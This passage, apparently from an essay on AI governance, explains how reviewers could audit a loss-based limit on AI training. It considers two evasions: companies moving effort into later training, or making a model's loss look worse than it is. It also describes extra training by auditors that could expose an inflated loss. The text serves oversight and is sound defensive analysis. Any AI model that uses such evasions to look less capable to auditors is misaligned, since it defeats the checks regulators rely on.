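Reviewers could use Ivanov's method to check whether the limit was failing, by recalculating every few months how fast capability is growing at a fixed loss. A sudden acceleration would suggest either that companies had moved their effort to later training or that they were making the loss look worse. The auditors' extra training could help distinguish the two, because it should lower the loss sharply only if a company had inflated it.
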